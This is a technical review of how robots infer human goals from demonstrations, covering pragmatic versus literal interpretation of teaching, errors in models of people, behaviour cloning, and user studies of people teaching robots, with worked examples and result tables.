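U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

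1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching person, so a literal robot cannot do better with that person.
2. A teaching person adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so a pragmatic robot cannot do better with that person.

The second step requires only that people do no worse with a literal robot than if they had ignored it, so they don't have to teach perfectly. The robot does have to respond optimally to the kind of person it assumes.

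The mismatched pairs rank second and fourth, so reading a teacher literally works at least as well as reading a literal person pragmatically, whatever the task. The simulations by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues are not an exception. Their "pragmatic" learner did much better than a literal one even with an ordinary teacher, but it was not a best response to a model of teaching, so the third step does not apply to it.

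### What a designer has to compare

The two mismatched pairs are a literal robot with a person who teaches and a pragmatic robot with a person who doesn't, so part of the literal robot's advantage in this comparison comes from its partner's teaching. A designer can choose only the robot. For a given person, the ranking shows only that the robot's model should match that person, which means a pragmatic robot for a teacher and a literal one for everybody else.

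If a share *p* of people teach, the pragmatic robot is the better choice on average when

p × (what a literal robot loses with a teacher) > (1 − p) × (what a pragmatic robot loses with a literal person)

The first loss is U(teaching, pragmatic) − U(teaching, literal), and the second is U(literal, literal) − U(literal, pragmatic). The theorem does not say which is larger. Both of these invented games obey the ranking:

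| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching person, pragmatic robot | 10 | 10 |
| Teaching person, literal robot | 5 | 9 |
| Literal person, literal robot | 4 | 8 |
| Literal person, pragmatic robot | 3 | 0 |
| Share of teachers above which the pragmatic robot is better | 17% | 89% |

The ranking implies that the literal robot's worst-case payoff across the two kinds of people is never below the pragmatic robot's. A designer who cares only about the worst case should therefore build the literal robot, even in the first game, where it guarantees 4 points instead of 3. But in that game, the literal robot earns 5 points fewer than the pragmatic robot with every teacher.

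### The price of being too sure

In the pavement example, the two robots make the same guesses and differ only in confidence. A logarithmic rule measures what that difference costs:

penalty = −log₂ (probability that the robot gave to the truth)

A robot that gave the truth a probability of 1/2 receives a penalty of 1 bit, one that gave it 1/4 receives 2 bits, and one that gave it 0 receives an infinite penalty. The robot gets the lowest average penalty by assigning exactly the probabilities that the evidence justifies.

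The next table applies this rule to a single walk, starting from even odds that the grass is forbidden. After a walk on the pavement, the literal robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to "forbidden". The other robots are pragmatic to different degrees. The teachers here make no mistakes and always use the grass when it is allowed.

| Robot's belief in "forbidden" after pavement | Average penalty with literal people | Average penalty with teachers | Share of teachers needed to beat the literal robot |
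| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 (literal robot) | 0.69 | 0.29 | – |
| 4/5 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 29% |
| 10/11 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.01 | 77% |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 | 100% |

A robot can gain at most 0.29 bits by reading a teacher pragmatically, but it can lose an unlimited amount by being too sure of what it infers from a literal person. This is the best argument for caution about pragmatic robots, but it applies much less to a mildly pragmatic robot, which is the better choice in this example if three in ten people teach.

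Few household mistakes are infinitely bad, so the logarithmic rule overstates the danger for most tasks. It fits best where a confident robot would take an irreversible action without asking.

### People who were told to teach

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on coloured-tile demonstrations Ho and colleagues had collected from people either doing the task or showing it to a partner. Each robot picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The models of people used the settings that had best matched the same demonstrations in earlier work.

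As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal one when people were teaching, though that difference could be due to chance. Still, if a literal robot does at least as well with both kinds of people, no proportion of teachers would justify using a pragmatic one.

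The pragmatic robot did better, as expected, with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem lies in how real teachers differ from the model. Overconfidence alone can't explain the problem, because the researchers scored only each robot's best guess. The pragmatic robot must have ranked a wrong reward function first more often than its theory predicts.

The test in some ways favored the pragmatic robot, whose model had been tuned to the same people. But both robots started with equal belief in each goal, which helped the literal robot, because it is hardest to teach when it starts out expecting the wrong goal. The data come from one task and about 30 people in each group.

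### Teachers who do not always teach

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people who had been told to teach were just doing the task, so they checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those told to teach. The teaching group had only about 30 people, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure runs from roughly 52 to 83 per cent. That figure is also only an indirect estimate of how many people taught, since somebody may teach in a way that neither model describes.

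In a simulation where people followed the pedagogic model only 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

A second simulation mixed the two models within each demonstration. At every step, the person acted on the pedagogic model with probability α and on the literal model otherwise (this is not the α that measures how hard a teacher tries). With α set to 0.5, the best single value for all the teachers, the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. With a separate α for each person, its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

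Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. The mixture therefore explains about ten percentage points of lost accuracy, but not why the pragmatic robot lost its whole advantage. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown differences between people and the model, and they consider these differences a stronger reason than the mixture to prefer the literal robot.

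Some of those differences may be moves that people make even though a model gives such moves almost no probability. A mixture with an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted the teachers far better than either pure model, although it is almost identical to one of them, and this can happen when people make such moves. If the pedagogic model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it 0.3, mixing in 1 per cent of the literal model makes the move about 3,000 times as likely.

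### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the robot the mixture, which predicts people better, but the robot inferred the rewards no more accurately. They explain that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want.

Their proof uses a small example with two goals and three possible behaviours. The last two rows show what nine people did.

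| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1, person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, person wants B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, person wants B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| People who wanted A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People who wanted B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying the probabilities of all nine choices gives (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for the first model and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for the second, so the data are four times as probable under the first. When the robot infers people's goals, only the three people in the middle matter, because "left" always means A and "right" always means B. The robot starts by treating both goals as equally likely. With the first model, it gives the true goal of each of those three people a probability of 1/2, so the product is 1/8, or 0.125. With the second, it gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. One of the three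 wanted A and two wanted B, so the product is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148.

(The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2. That would give 8/81, which is *less* than 1/8 and would contradict the claim. It appears to be a misprint, and the claim holds once it is corrected.)

The example proves the claim, but only because the robot's prior is wrong. The first model matches the observed behaviour perfectly, but it infers worse because the robot assumed that the goals were equally common when twice as many people wanted B as A. The second model's error happens to cancel out the error in the prior. With the correct prior of 1/3 for A, the first model would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and the second only 16/125, or 0.128.

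Even when its prior is right, a model that predicts people's movements better can be worse at inferring their goals. Suppose that goals A and B are equally common, and that 95 per cent of people move quickly whichever they want. People who want A go left 80 per cent of the time, and people who want B go right just as often. One model gets the speeds right but treats direction as a coin toss, while another gets the directions right but treats speed as a coin toss. Somebody who wants A will most often move quickly to the left, which the first model gives a probability of 0.475 and the second only 0.40. Yet a robot using the first model learns nothing about the goal. Similarly, a detailed model of how people teach could owe most of its predictive accuracy to habits that have nothing to do with the reward.

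Engineers could instead train a model directly on the accuracy of its inferences, though Milli and Dragan note that this is mathematically harder. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer rewards from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is already known. This avoids assuming how people choose, but it needs labelled examples. In the block-stacking simulations of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a neural network trained to name the goal of a pedagogic demonstration was right 46 per cent of the time after 100 demonstrations per goal, compared with 69 per cent for Bayesian inference. After 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the figures were 82 and 85 per cent.

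### Does a pragmatic robot give people more control?

In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac judge a robot by what a person *could* get it to do, rather than by how well it performs with people as they happen to behave. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, even if its model of the person is inaccurate, and that this gives the person more control over the result.

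Their block-building example is a good test of this argument, because both standards can be calculated. Suppose one person in five wants the low shape, the robot knows this, and everybody is perfectly rational. The literal robot then always builds the tall shape, because of the inference ceiling. The pragmatic robot builds the low shape after a side placement and the tall one after a top placement. A literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time. The average points are:

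| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching person | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot is therefore better on average only if more than half of people teach. That threshold would be 78 per cent if one person in ten wanted the low shape, and 14 per cent if three in ten did. If a third or more wanted it, both robots would place the same blocks.

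The averages don't show who gets the wrong shape. The literal robot builds the wrong shape for everyone who wants the low one, and they can't prevent it. The pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for half of the literal people who want the tall one. In a population where nobody teaches, that is 40 per cent of people, twice as many as with the literal robot, but each of them could have avoided the mistake by starting on top. If people use the robot often and notice the pattern, the pragmatic robot's mistakes should become rarer, but the literal robot's will not.

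Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a suitable action exists, but not that users will find it in time. A robot that responds strongly to deliberate cues also responds strongly to accidental ones, so someone who doesn't know the convention may find the robot unpredictable despite the extra control. Their comparison also leaves out simpler ways to redirect a robot, such as saying "the low one" or taking the block out of its gripper. With these, a person could correct even a literal robot.

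### How much do wrong models of people matter in general?

Teaching is only one way people depart from the noisily optimal model. Chan, Critch and Dragan compared several others in *Human irrationality* (2021). They simulated people with various biases and gave a robot either the correct model of the bias or the usual noisily optimal one. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. For instance, a shortsighted person may settle for a nearby reward because they look only a few steps ahead. A robot that assumes they plan far ahead will infer that they care little about the larger reward further on.

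Misjudging how random a person's choices are does less harm. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), somebody who is more or less random than the robot assumes looks the same as somebody pursuing a scaled version of the same reward. The resulting shortfall in the demonstrations grows at most with the square of the mismatch. Mistaking someone who is simply doing the task for a teacher is a different kind of error, because teaching changes which actions are best and not just how reliably people choose them.

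Theoretical results on small errors point in both directions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can ruin the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a smoothness condition called log-concavity, they prove instead that

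average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

where *c* measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward. Better models then guarantee a smaller maximum error. In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward also fell steadily as the model improved, including in a moon-landing game with data from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad.

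Hong and colleagues did not study teaching, and their condition may not hold for it. The condition is roughly that once an action has become less likely as a reward rises, it must not become more likely again as the reward rises further. A signalling code could break this condition, for example if people circled the best and worst tiles but ignored the ordinary ones.

Their measure of model error is still useful for the pavement example. When grass is allowed, the divergence between a flawless teacher and a literal model is 1 bit. The divergence between a literal person and a model of a flawless teacher is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to something the person does half the time. If the teacher uses permitted grass nine times out of ten, the two divergences are 0.53 and 0.74 bits. The literal model has the lower error here because it spreads probability over more behaviours,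 which has little to do with whether people really ignore observers.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the noisily optimal model tolerates some kinds of misspecification, but that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor, or in how actions are assumed to change the world, can lead to a badly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues prove that the effect of a wrong discount factor is limited. The results differ mainly because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over every possible reward function, including many that lead to the same behaviour, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single one.

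Most of Skalse and Abate's worst cases cannot arise in a task with eight candidate reward functions. These cases matter more for a household robot that has to consider anything a person might want.

A robot can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, this error makes the robot update towards the opposite of the true reward. Pragmatic robots are especially vulnerable because they draw conclusions from what a teacher did *not* do. Suppose that one walker in five is pushing a pram and cannot use the grass, and that the robot doesn't know this. If an otherwise flawless teacher walks on the pavement, the justified probability that the grass is forbidden is only 0.83, but the pragmatic robot is certain of it. If people are literal, the justified probability is 0.63,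 and the literal robot assigns 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who cannot avoid errors should lean towards the less harmful kind. This is also the most defensible version of Milli and Dragan's advice, provided someone has checked which error is less harmful for the task.

### Options between literal and pragmatic

A designer can give the robot a probability for each kind of person. In the pavement example, a robot that expects half of all people to teach flawlessly and half to be literal assigns a probability of 4/5 to grass being forbidden after seeing one walk on the pavement. Compared with the literal robot, it loses 0.05 bits if nobody teaches and gains 0.13 if everybody does. If the same person later crosses the lawn, the robot corrects its mistake and concludes that grass is allowed and that this person was not a flawless teacher.

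Milli and Dragan found that a mixture did not help on real data, which casts doubt on this apparently easy improvement. That may be because their mixture blended the two models move by move, which isn't quite the same as inferring which kind of person is demonstrating. A more worrying possibility is that real teachers differ from both models, in which case no weighting of the two would be enough.

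Cautious updating protects against a wider range of errors, because the robot does not need to know how its model is wrong. A simple method is to take the odds that each observation provides and raise them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1/2, a pragmatic robot that would have reached odds of 10 to 1 reaches only about 3 to 1, a belief of 0.76 instead of 0.91. But the robot also learns more slowly from good evidence. After five walks on the pavement, a literal robot would be 85 per cent sure that grass is forbidden instead of 97 per cent. The method also does not help a robot that considers some behaviour impossible, because a probability of zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

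Robots can be cautious in how they act as well as in what they infer. Skalse and Abate recommend evaluating learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other data, and planning for the possibility that the reward is wrong.

The robot can also ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives the example of somebody who carries a cup of coffee across a table and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the distance, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The usual model has one number for how consistently a person acts, but this method has one for each feature of the task:

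P(path | reward) ∝ exp(sum over features of [attention to the feature × its true weight × its amount on the path])

If a person pays no attention to a feature while demonstrating, every possible weight for that feature fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind will not help. The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. A language model helps it ignore features that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this distance into account.

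Variation is an ambiguous clue when people teach, because a teacher may vary something on purpose to show that it doesn't matter, as with the sets of even numbers. Asking a question helps in that case too. It also gives the robot good reason to read the demonstrations that follow pragmatically, while still reading the earlier ones literally, because a person who has just heard what the robot is unsure about is probably trying to teach it. However, a robot that has become certain too early will never ask, so asking works best combined with a mixture or cautious updating.

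Finally, designers can leave the robot literal and help people teach it, as Milli and Dragan suggest. The second step of their proof supports this, and in their human data the most accurate pair was the literal robot with people who were teaching. A simple robot may also be easier to teach, because people can better predict what it will conclude.

Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a machine infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of bringing people's choices closer to the model the algorithm assumes. Training people to follow the model worked well, and so did showing them the quantities the model assumes they weigh. Rewording the question helped less consistently.

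These people were choosing between behaviours, not demonstrating them, and the aim was to make the algorithm's model of them accurate. Helping people teach a robot that takes demonstrations literally makes the robot's model of them less accurate, but usually improves the result. It also requires people who are willing to learn how the robot interprets demonstrations, which is reasonable to ask of its owner but not of a guest who happens to be cooking.

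## Trials in which people teach robots and software assistants

People who show a task to a machine may omit or change the signals they would give another person. In *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008) asked 36 adults to sort coloured cards, tie a shoe and solve a ring puzzle for three learners: a computer program with a camera and a mechanical gripper, a three-year-old, and an adult from an Amazonian tribe unfamiliar with Western culture. Participants saw only a picture of each learner, so nothing the learner did could influence them. The experimenters asked them not to speak and recorded their movements with sensors on their wrists.

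People gave the program fewer social cues per second than they gave the two humans. They less often looked at it, pointed, smiled, repeated steps, or made deliberate mistakes to show what to avoid. They may have thought a program couldn't use such cues, and they would have been partly right. Herberg and colleagues point out that people repeat a step to draw attention to it, but a machine that simply copies what it sees would do the step twice.

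The evidence about the movements themselves is weaker. People moved faster for the program, covered more distance with each movement and stopped more abruptly, but the overall test on five measures fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). A strict correction for testing five measures would require a p-value below 0.01, which only the difference in speed meets (p = 0.002). Herberg and colleagues had predicted slower movements for the program, because slow movements are easier to divide into steps. They suggest people may have partly imitated how they expected a machine to move. Parents mostly slow down for infants, but a robot that relied on slowness to recognise teaching might mistake these demonstrations for ordinary work.

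Each participant did a task for all three learners in a row, which encouraged them to think about how the learners differed. In a pilot study without this arrangement, only two of ten measures differed between a computer learner and a human learner. People who now talk to AI systems every day may also expect more of a program than participants did in 2008.

### People respond to a robot that seems to pay attention

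In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) used a full-size humanoid robot that reacted to people without remote control. They analysed data from 58 adults with little or no experience of robots, who each demonstrated eight actions. The way of moving mattered in four of the actions, such as wiping a window, and only the end position mattered in the other four, such as hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot either reproduced the whole path or moved the object straight to its end position. The person could then repeat the demonstration as often as they liked. The robot did not learn from these repeats, because the researchers had decided in advance how it would copy each action.

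The robot's gaze affected how people moved even in their first demonstration of each action:

| Robot's gaze during the demonstration | Speed of the object | Length of the demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the object or looked ahead to where it would end up | 0.24 m/s | 9.0 s |
| Switched at random between relevant places | 0.28 m/s | 8.9 s |
| Stayed fixed | 0.32 m/s | 6.7 s |

People moved a quarter more slowly for the robot whose gaze followed the object than for the one with a fixed gaze. They did not reliably change the range of their movements or how much they paused. Vollmer and colleagues could not reliably distinguish demonstrations for the robot with a random gaze from those for the robot whose gaze followed the object, so people may slow down for any robot that looks around in a lifelike way, whether or not it seems to understand.

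People demonstrated an action 2.6 times on average when the robot went straight to the end position, and 1.6 times when it copied the demonstrated path. They seemed to want the path copied even for actions where only the end position should have mattered. The paper's figures give averages of 2.3 and 1.6 demonstrations for those actions, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference is reliable. If a robot correctly ignores an exaggerated movement, the person may therefore repeat the demonstration, thinking the robot missed something.

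Vollmer and colleagues did not include a human learner, so their experiment cannot establish whether people exaggerate more for a robot or for a child. It does suggest that people adapt to a robot that only appears to be learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, found the same in a review of 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of those studies the robot's knowledge never changed, yet scripted gaze and responses were enough to make people exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. (The review was not systematic, since all 20 studies came from one paper's reference list.)

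How often people signal to a robot depends partly on how the robot behaves. A designer who has measured how consistently people teach a robot with a moving head cannot assume the same figure for one with a fixed camera.

To choose helpful demonstrations, people also need some idea of how the robot learns. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm learning by trial and error. Viewers described the robots' goals, knowledge and reasoning much as they might describe a person's. Although they had just read an introduction to reinforcement learning, they explicitly mentioned machine-learning mechanisms in only eight of 1,105 statements. In the researchers' earlier interviews with nine other people, at least one said that a simulated agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward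 did not include safety. None of these people taught a robot, but a teacher with the same beliefs might teach it as if it reasoned like a human.

### Odd movements that are not messages

Robotics researchers usually ask what went wrong in a strange demonstration. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) cites an older list of five causes by Kaiser and colleagues: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, situations too limited to generalise from, and a wrongly specified intention. The list has no category for movements meant to inform a partner, so an exaggerated lift would presumably count as an unnecessary action.

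Demonstrators make some odd movements to get information for themselves. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), 40 people with no special training each controlled a robot arm to put toppings on ice cream, and 34 succeeded. Fourteen shook the jar slightly after picking it up to test whether the gripper held it firmly. Seventeen poured out a few toppings first to check that the jar was in the right place.

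A robot that looks for messages in people's movements could easily mistake the shake for one, because it goes back and forth and does nothing to the ice cream. Suppose one person in five wants to teach the robot that a firm grip matters, and half of those people shake the jar. If the robot assumes that only 5 per cent of other people would shake it, seeing a shake raises the probability it assigns to teaching from 0.20 to 0.71. If it instead uses a figure of 35 per cent, the share who shook the jar for their own reasons in this experiment, the probability rises only to 0.26. One way to tell the two groups apart would be to change what people can see or feel. People who shake the jar for their own reasons should do so less if the controls let them feel the grip, whereas those who are teaching would have as much reason to shake it as before.

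The controls can also distort a movement. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joystick that moves an arm in only one plane at a time. The person must switch modes, which breaks the path into segments. Parents of the youngest children in Rohlfing and colleagues' study also made straight movements with stops at the corners. A robot that treated this pattern as a sign of teaching would therefore find teaching in almost every joystick demonstration.

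Li and colleagues let the robot explore shorter and smoother paths than the person could produce, and it completed tasks faster than robots trained with common imitation methods. This method suits demonstrations in which the joystick causes the detours. But a robot that looks for shortcuts could also remove a detour the person made on purpose, unless its training includes other information about why the detour mattered.

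Other demonstrations are mistakes. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot by guiding its arm, using a joystick or making gestures. They first did the tasks themselves with one hand, to get used to what a single arm can do. Even so, the researchers judged about 4 per cent of the demonstrations unsafe, because replaying them could have damaged the robot or the equipment.

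A demonstration can also be fine for a person but unsuitable for a robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who makes the robot pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, which may slip out of the gripper. The researchers therefore study how to select demonstrations that the robot can reproduce reliably. This method would remove an exaggerated movement only if the movement made the robot fail.

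### Systems that interpret what a person does

A person can also teach a robot by pushing its arm while it works. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues treated such pushes as information about the robot's intended goal rather than as disturbances to resist. Robots that interpret pushes with the noisily optimal model can infer the wrong goal when the person pushes for a reason that the model doesn't include.

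Bobu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 and 2020. As *Robots That Know What to Ask* explains, the robot can estimate both the reward and how consistently the person is pursuing it (β in the earlier sections). If none of the rewards it considers explains a push well, its estimate of β falls and it learns little from that push.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup and assigns equal probability to two goals the person might have: keeping the cup away from a laptop, or keeping it close to the table. A sideways push scores one point if the person cares about the laptop, and a downward push scores one point if they care about the table. An upward push loses a point if they care about the table. All other combinations score zero. The person pushes the cup upwards to clear a cable that the robot has no information about.

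| Direction of the push | Belief in "laptop" if β is fixed at 3 | Belief in "laptop" if β may be 0 or 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Upwards | 0.95 | 0.53 |

With a fixed β, the robot becomes almost certain that the person cares about the laptop, only because the push would be even stranger if they cared about the table. When the robot also allows for a β of zero, meaning the push is unrelated to either aim, its estimate hardly changes. However, it also learns less from the sideways push, which was a good one.

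This protects the robot from misinterpreting pushes made for reasons its hypotheses don't cover, but it would also cause the robot to miss many deliberate signals. An exaggerated push that made sense only as a message would fit none of the robot's hypotheses, so the robot would lower β and ignore it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* also reports a trial in which 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The trial used the paper's own system, which has a separate β for each feature. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot either gave no information, performed its current attempt, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Everyone had already heard all four aims of the task, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature.

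| Before the new demonstrations | Change in the quality of the robot's chosen paths (0 to 1 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| No information | −0.018 |
| Robot performed its attempt | −0.016 |
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 |

The differences are reliable but small, and they come mainly from how the robot used the demonstrations. The robot assumed that the person had concentrated on a particular feature, and paid less attention to the rest, only after naming that feature. When the researchers applied this assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer reliable. Without the assumption, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the result slightly worse (−0.017).

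The people did respond to the explanation, though. Most said they had emphasised the feature the robot named, and their movements became less consistent on the others. A robot that gave all features the same β could mistake this inconsistency for indifference to the mug tipping over. When people instead watched the robot's own attempt, they often misjudged which feature it had got wrong. The system assumes that a request directs the person's attention, rather than modelling a wish to teach. This assumption is simpler and was mostly true in this trial.

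Robots can also combine actions with speech. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking robot that uses a language model to propose meals that fit what the person has said and done so far. If someone asks for a healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, the robot considers fruit oatmeal and a parfait, and may ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It asks when

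uncertainty about the meal > cost of interrupting × log(number of possible meals)

where uncertainty is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, −Σ p log p. With three equally likely meals, the entropy is log 3, so the robot asks whenever the cost is below 1. If it gives one meal a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, it asks only when the cost is below about 0.58. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls, which stops the robot from asking again immediately.

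Ghose and colleagues simulated 967 meals without giving the robot a list of possible recipes. The table shows results with the smaller of two language models, except for the actions-only method, whose results are shown as reported.

| Evidence the robot used | Guesses that named the right meal | Unnecessary steps per meal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words only, with the language model choosing each step | 56% | 13.1 |
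| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Words and actions | 58% | 4.9 |
| Words, actions and questions | 75% | 4.1 |

Combining words and actions hardly improved the robot's best guess, but it greatly reduced the number of unhelpful steps. The questions, about two per meal, improved the guesses much more. However, the simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they followed ready-made recipes instead of choosing actions to inform the robot. The system treats each action as a step towards the meal. Its language model might still recognise a hint, such as someone conspicuously holding up a blender, but the simulation did not test this.

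The real-world test consisted of three trials with members of the research group, who had to say each action aloud because the robot could not recognise actions by sight. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to respond at each step. People who have to describe every action and wait that long for a response have little reason to signal through their movements.

### What happens when a robot copies the movement

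Many robots do not infer a goal at all. In behaviour cloning, the most direct form of learning from demonstration, engineers train a policy, a program that chooses the robot's next movement from what its sensors detect. The training adjusts the policy to maximise

sum over all recorded moments of log P(demonstrated movement | what the sensors detected)

The formula contains no reward and no model of the demonstrator. If every demonstration lifts a cup 10 cm higher than necessary, the policy that fits best does the same. The sensors may record the cup and the shelf but not whether the person thought the robot already knew the task, so the policy cannot learn that the extra height was meant for a learner. If people lifted the cup higher only for the top shelf, the robot would copy that difference too, which might happen to make its movements easier for a human partner to interpret.

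The same applies to a software assistant trained on recorded clicks. If people circle a button with the pointer before pressing it, the assistant may learn to circle the button too.

Varied demonstrations cause a different problem. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) scripted sets of 30 simulated demonstrations that all completed the task. The path, grip and timing were consistent in one condition, and one of these varied in each of the others. They trained a diffusion policy on each set. This kind of policy produces a movement by starting with a random one and gradually removing the noise. The table shows how often the resulting robots succeeded, with each figure based on 40 attempts.

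| What varied between demonstrations | Grasping an object | Inserting a peg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10% | 12.5% |
| Angle of the grip | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0% |

These results concern inconsistency, not exaggeration. If a teacher exaggerated in the same way every time, the demonstrations could be easy to copy, and the robot would then reliably reproduce the exaggeration. But the robot might learn a policy that fails if the teacher varied the size of a movement to hold attention, or stopped exaggerating once the robot seemed to understand. The variation in timing is especially relevant because people often slow down or pause when they teach.

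The size of the effect probably depends on the amount of data. Sun and colleagues chose 30 demonstrations because that was the smallest number that reliably worked in their set-up, which leaves little room for variation. They also tested only one kind of policy, trained from scratch for each task. Models such as π0, trained on thousands of hours of recordings, may be less affected by differences between demonstrators. But if most of the recordings contain the same exaggeration, adding more recordings like them would not remove it.

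Engineers can relax the requirement that a robot copy demonstrations exactly. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) lets the robot consider other actions that an imperfect teacher might have been trying to show, then look for a simple policy that explains all the demonstrations together. In one example, the robot learns to hit a puck every time although the person sometimes missed. The method separates what people intend from what they do, but it treats the difference as error. It probably corrects an occasional slip more easily than an exaggeration that appears in every demonstration, because a simple policy can reproduce a consistent exaggeration.

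Sun and colleagues trained the demonstrators instead. Twenty people who knew nothing about robotics moved objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual gripper at their fingertips. Half practised with 90 demonstrations in which the headset also displayed a corridor for the path, the correct grip angle and a speed limit. The others practised just as much without this guidance. Afterwards everybody recorded new demonstrations unaided, and the researchers trained a separate policy for each person and task.

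| Task | Robot's success after guided practice | Robot's success after unguided practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting the prism used in practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Lifting five kinds of fruit, two months later | 85% | 46% |

The two groups performed about equally badly before practising. Guided practice reduced the variation in the prism paths by 85 per cent, while unguided practice left it unchanged, so people do not seem to discover on their own what this kind of robot needs. They had no chance to see how well the robot learned from their earlier attempts. Following an expert's path under a speed limit leaves little room to exaggerate movements, so the training may have removed signals along with careless variation, but the researchers did not measure signals separately.

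Participants could be consistent while demonstrating more than one way of doing the task. Two months after the training, they demonstrated how to reach an object by passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, 30 times each. Robots taught by the guided group used both routes and succeeded in 48.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 24.5 per cent for robots taught by the other group.
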